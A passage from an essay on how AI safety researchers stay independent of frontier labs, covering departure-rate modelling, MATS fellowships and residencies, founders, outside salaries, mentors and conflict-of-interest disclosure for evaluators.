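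The fund wants donations, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also lists as a benefit that some former grantees now work with or for major labs, so independent money can pay for an audition too. A grant protects a researcher's choice of topic only if it lasts long enough that she doesn't have to start impressing her next employer halfway through.

### Who stays outside?

Training more people doesn't necessarily make the outside field larger. Imagine that 20 researchers join it every year, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any given year. A new fellowship then doubles the number of recruits, but its connections to the labs raise the chance of leaving to 25 per cent. Once the numbers settle, the field looks like this:

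| | Before the fellowship | After the fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| New researchers each year | 20 | 40 |
| Chance of leaving each year | 10% | 25% |
| Total researchers | 200 | 160 |
| Researchers with at least five years' experience | 118 | 38 |

The total falls by a fifth, but the number of experienced researchers falls by two-thirds. To get back to 118 experienced researchers at the higher departure rate, the field would have to recruit about 124 people a year. If the fellowship had doubled recruitment without making people more likely to leave, the field would have 400 researchers, 236 of them experienced. These figures are invented. Nobody appears to have published the real departure rates, which would be more useful than another count of the people a fellowship has trained.

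Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepts that the company may be taking too much of the safety community's talent, which could lead to groupthink, less willingness to speak out against Anthropic, and too much reliance on one institution. He joined anyway because he thought Anthropic was the best place for him to do that work. If many people make the same reasonable decision, talent will become more concentrated there.

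Nobody has reliably measured how far this has gone. One participant in an online argument guessed from his own spreadsheets that about 55 per cent of the safety talent in effective altruism works at Anthropic. He weighted people by how talented he thought they were, so others can't easily check the figure, and at least one person doubted it.

Some former lab staff now lead outside organisations. Jacob Hilton, formerly of OpenAI, runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Its founder, Paul Christiano, also came from OpenAI and now heads safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Transformer. People like them know how labs make decisions, which is hard to learn from outside. But 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of former lab employees, especially those who still own shares. Readers may also be less likely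 to trust a researcher with shares when she reports on her old employer.

People who leave a lab don't always return to the outside field. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of very powerful AI had left. One of them, Jan Leike, had gone to Anthropic. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes similar, more recent moves. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, and Lilian Weng left the start-up Thinking Machines, reportedly to rejoin OpenAI. These famous people aren't a representative sample of safety staff, but their moves show that high turnover at labs needn't send anyone back to the outside field.

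### Would more founders help?

New organisations could give experienced people somewhere to work outside the labs. By MATS's count, roughly 10 per cent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the independent evaluator Apollo Research, trained as a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd argues that the field gives researchers more status, better pay and easier access to advisers than it gives founders. Grantmakers have also sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new groups. As a result, he thinks, potential founders become researchers or leave the field. He wants funders to invite applications for new organisations, and careers advisers to treat founding one as a normal career. Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest because he founded an organisation himself, and he calls the post "hot takes"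 with less support than he would like.

According to Kidd, the AI safety research workforce is growing by 25 per cent a year, while applications to MATS are growing by 50 per cent a year from mentors and even faster from prospective fellows. He discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. At its current rate, it would grow only sixfold in that time. Tenfold growth would require an increase of about 33 per cent a year, and hundredfold growth about 78 per cent.

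Oliver Habryka replied that anyone who just wants a bigger field can join Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can absorb plenty of talent. In his view, the field's growth has mostly fed the labs, where researchers face pressure to understate the risks. He also expects many young founders to end up building training environments for AI models to sell to labs. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka answered that this business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within two years.

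A company that depends on labs for its income would find it hard to set its own agenda, even if none of its staff wanted a lab job. So the number of new organisations matters less than who pays them and what they work on. Another commenter suggested founding an organisation only to work on a problem everyone else is neglecting, since someone who wants to evaluate models can already join METR. Such founders would do the most to widen the field's agenda, but funders would also find them the hardest to judge, having no similar organisation to compare them with.

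### Longer terms and residencies

A longer funded term gives a researcher time to finish a difficult project before she has to look for work, but it is expensive. MATS's autumn 2026 fellowship provides each fellow with $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. At those rates, ten weeks cost about $30,000 per person and two years cost $312,000, excluding housing, meals, travel and staff. A funder could pay for about ten short places with the money needed for one two-year place.

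Roughly 80 per cent of MATS fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts got one, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page. A commenter suspected that competition for extensions left fellows little time for workshops on strategy, but Kidd thought the pressure was probably modest because most fellows got in. The main fellowship has shrunk from 12 weeks to ten, which leaves fellows without an extension even less time for difficult questions.

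In August 2026 MATS announced a more ambitious scheme, a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. MATS promises that residents can take calculated risks "without fear of unconventional outcomes". The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet. The scheme's three tracks would affect independence differently.

The Bridge track prepares people for jobs elsewhere. It suits MATS alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab" because of visas, hiring cycles or a lack of space on a team. They choose their own research while MATS's Placement Desk looks for openings, makes introductions and writes referral letters. For these alumni, the residency could be a longer audition in which they receive a salary or stipend and know whom they need to impress. The track also takes professors who want to move into AI safety, and recent graduates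 who might otherwise take a conventional university post.

The Anchor track does more to keep people outside the labs. It offers a staff research position to people who want to develop their own agenda. The position lasts only one or two years, although MATS describes it as a long-term home. A resident whose project takes 18 months may have to start looking for another job before she finishes it. The third track, Incubation, helps people found organisations or new lines of research, and requires them to say in advance what would make them stop or change direction.

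Every track has a review every 12 weeks, which is about the length of an ordinary fellowship. MATS says it judges "reviewable evidence and demonstrated progress, not written updates alone". Regular reviews can stop someone from spending a year on a hopeless idea. They could also push residents back towards quick, visible results, unless the panel gives credit for a well-explained failure. MATS could help show whether it does by publishing how many residents continued after a block that produced no positive result.

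### Better-paid permanent posts

Having the option of a good permanent job outside the labs reduces what a researcher loses if a lab turns her down. In the earlier example, choosing the difficult project lowered a fellow's chance of a lab offer by 16.5 percentage points. If the lab pays $300,000 a year and her best outside option pays $150,000, she gives up about $25,000 a year on average by choosing that project. Raising the outside salary to $225,000 would halve the loss.

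For 100 researchers, the increase would cost $7.5 million a year before taxes and benefits. Coefficient Giving could probably afford this, since it already gives the field many times as much. There also used to be more good applicants than jobs. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an older post, estimated that many more candidates in one hiring round met a reasonable standard than the organisation could hire.

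Higher pay won't keep every researcher outside the labs. Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year, which Axios took as a sign that even well-funded start-ups struggle to keep their founders. Higher pay also wouldn't give outside researchers access to a lab's best models. But the biologists Stern studied accepted lower salaries for more involvement in science, so outside employers may not need to match the labs' salaries if they offer more freedom.

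The jobs also have to last. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that people left their jobs to start safety organisations when the FTX Future Fund was giving money away, and that the money disappeared a few months later. An endowment would be safer, but it would need about $5.6 million to pay one $225,000 salary indefinitely if it spent 4 per cent a year. It would also protect researchers from pressure by donors, because someone who has given the money outright, even a lab employee, can't threaten to withhold next year's grant.

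### Mentors, hiring and disclosure

More mentors from outside the labs would change which topics fellows can choose and whom they need to impress. A mentor can also protect difficult work, as Ngo tried to do by choosing fellows who were happy just to think. But fellows would have less contact with people who know the newest models, and their references might carry less weight with labs. Senior outsiders would also have less time for their own research.

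MATS rejects most people who apply to be mentors, so it may be able to choose more from outside the labs. One critic accuses it of dropping mentors who worked on the real problems in favour of people with easier ones, but gives no names or figures. Hobbhahn's career is a reason not to exclude lab mentors altogether. A smaller step would be to give their fellows a second adviser from outside the labs, which would also provide a reference from someone with no stake in the lab's agenda.

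Labs could also reduce the pressure to produce papers by reading applicants' unfinished work. At three hours each, 2,000 applications would take an expert 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. A shortlist of 200 would take 600 hours. The residency's Anchor track already accepts people without peer-reviewed publications. It asks for evidence that they can make progress on an open-ended problem, and for two referees who have supervised or evaluated their work, according to MATS.

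This could make personal connections more important. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose people for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. A stranger with a finished paper at least has something to show. Labs could limit the problem by removing names from drafts before experts read them, though in such a small field some readers would recognise the work.

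Disclosure would help only with evaluators, not with students choosing a topic. An evaluator could tell her employer when she applies to a lab, and stop working on that lab's models until she has an answer. Her colleagues would then know about the conflict before the report came out, whereas the Dodd-Frank rules for credit analysts apply only after someone has changed jobs. But she would have to tell her boss that she may leave, and the organisation may have few people to replace her.

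Many evaluators might keep quiet, as Lourie's stock analysts did. But labs have records of who applies, so an evaluation agreement could require the lab to check those records for the evaluators' names, with the evaluators' consent, and report any match to the head of the evaluation organisation.
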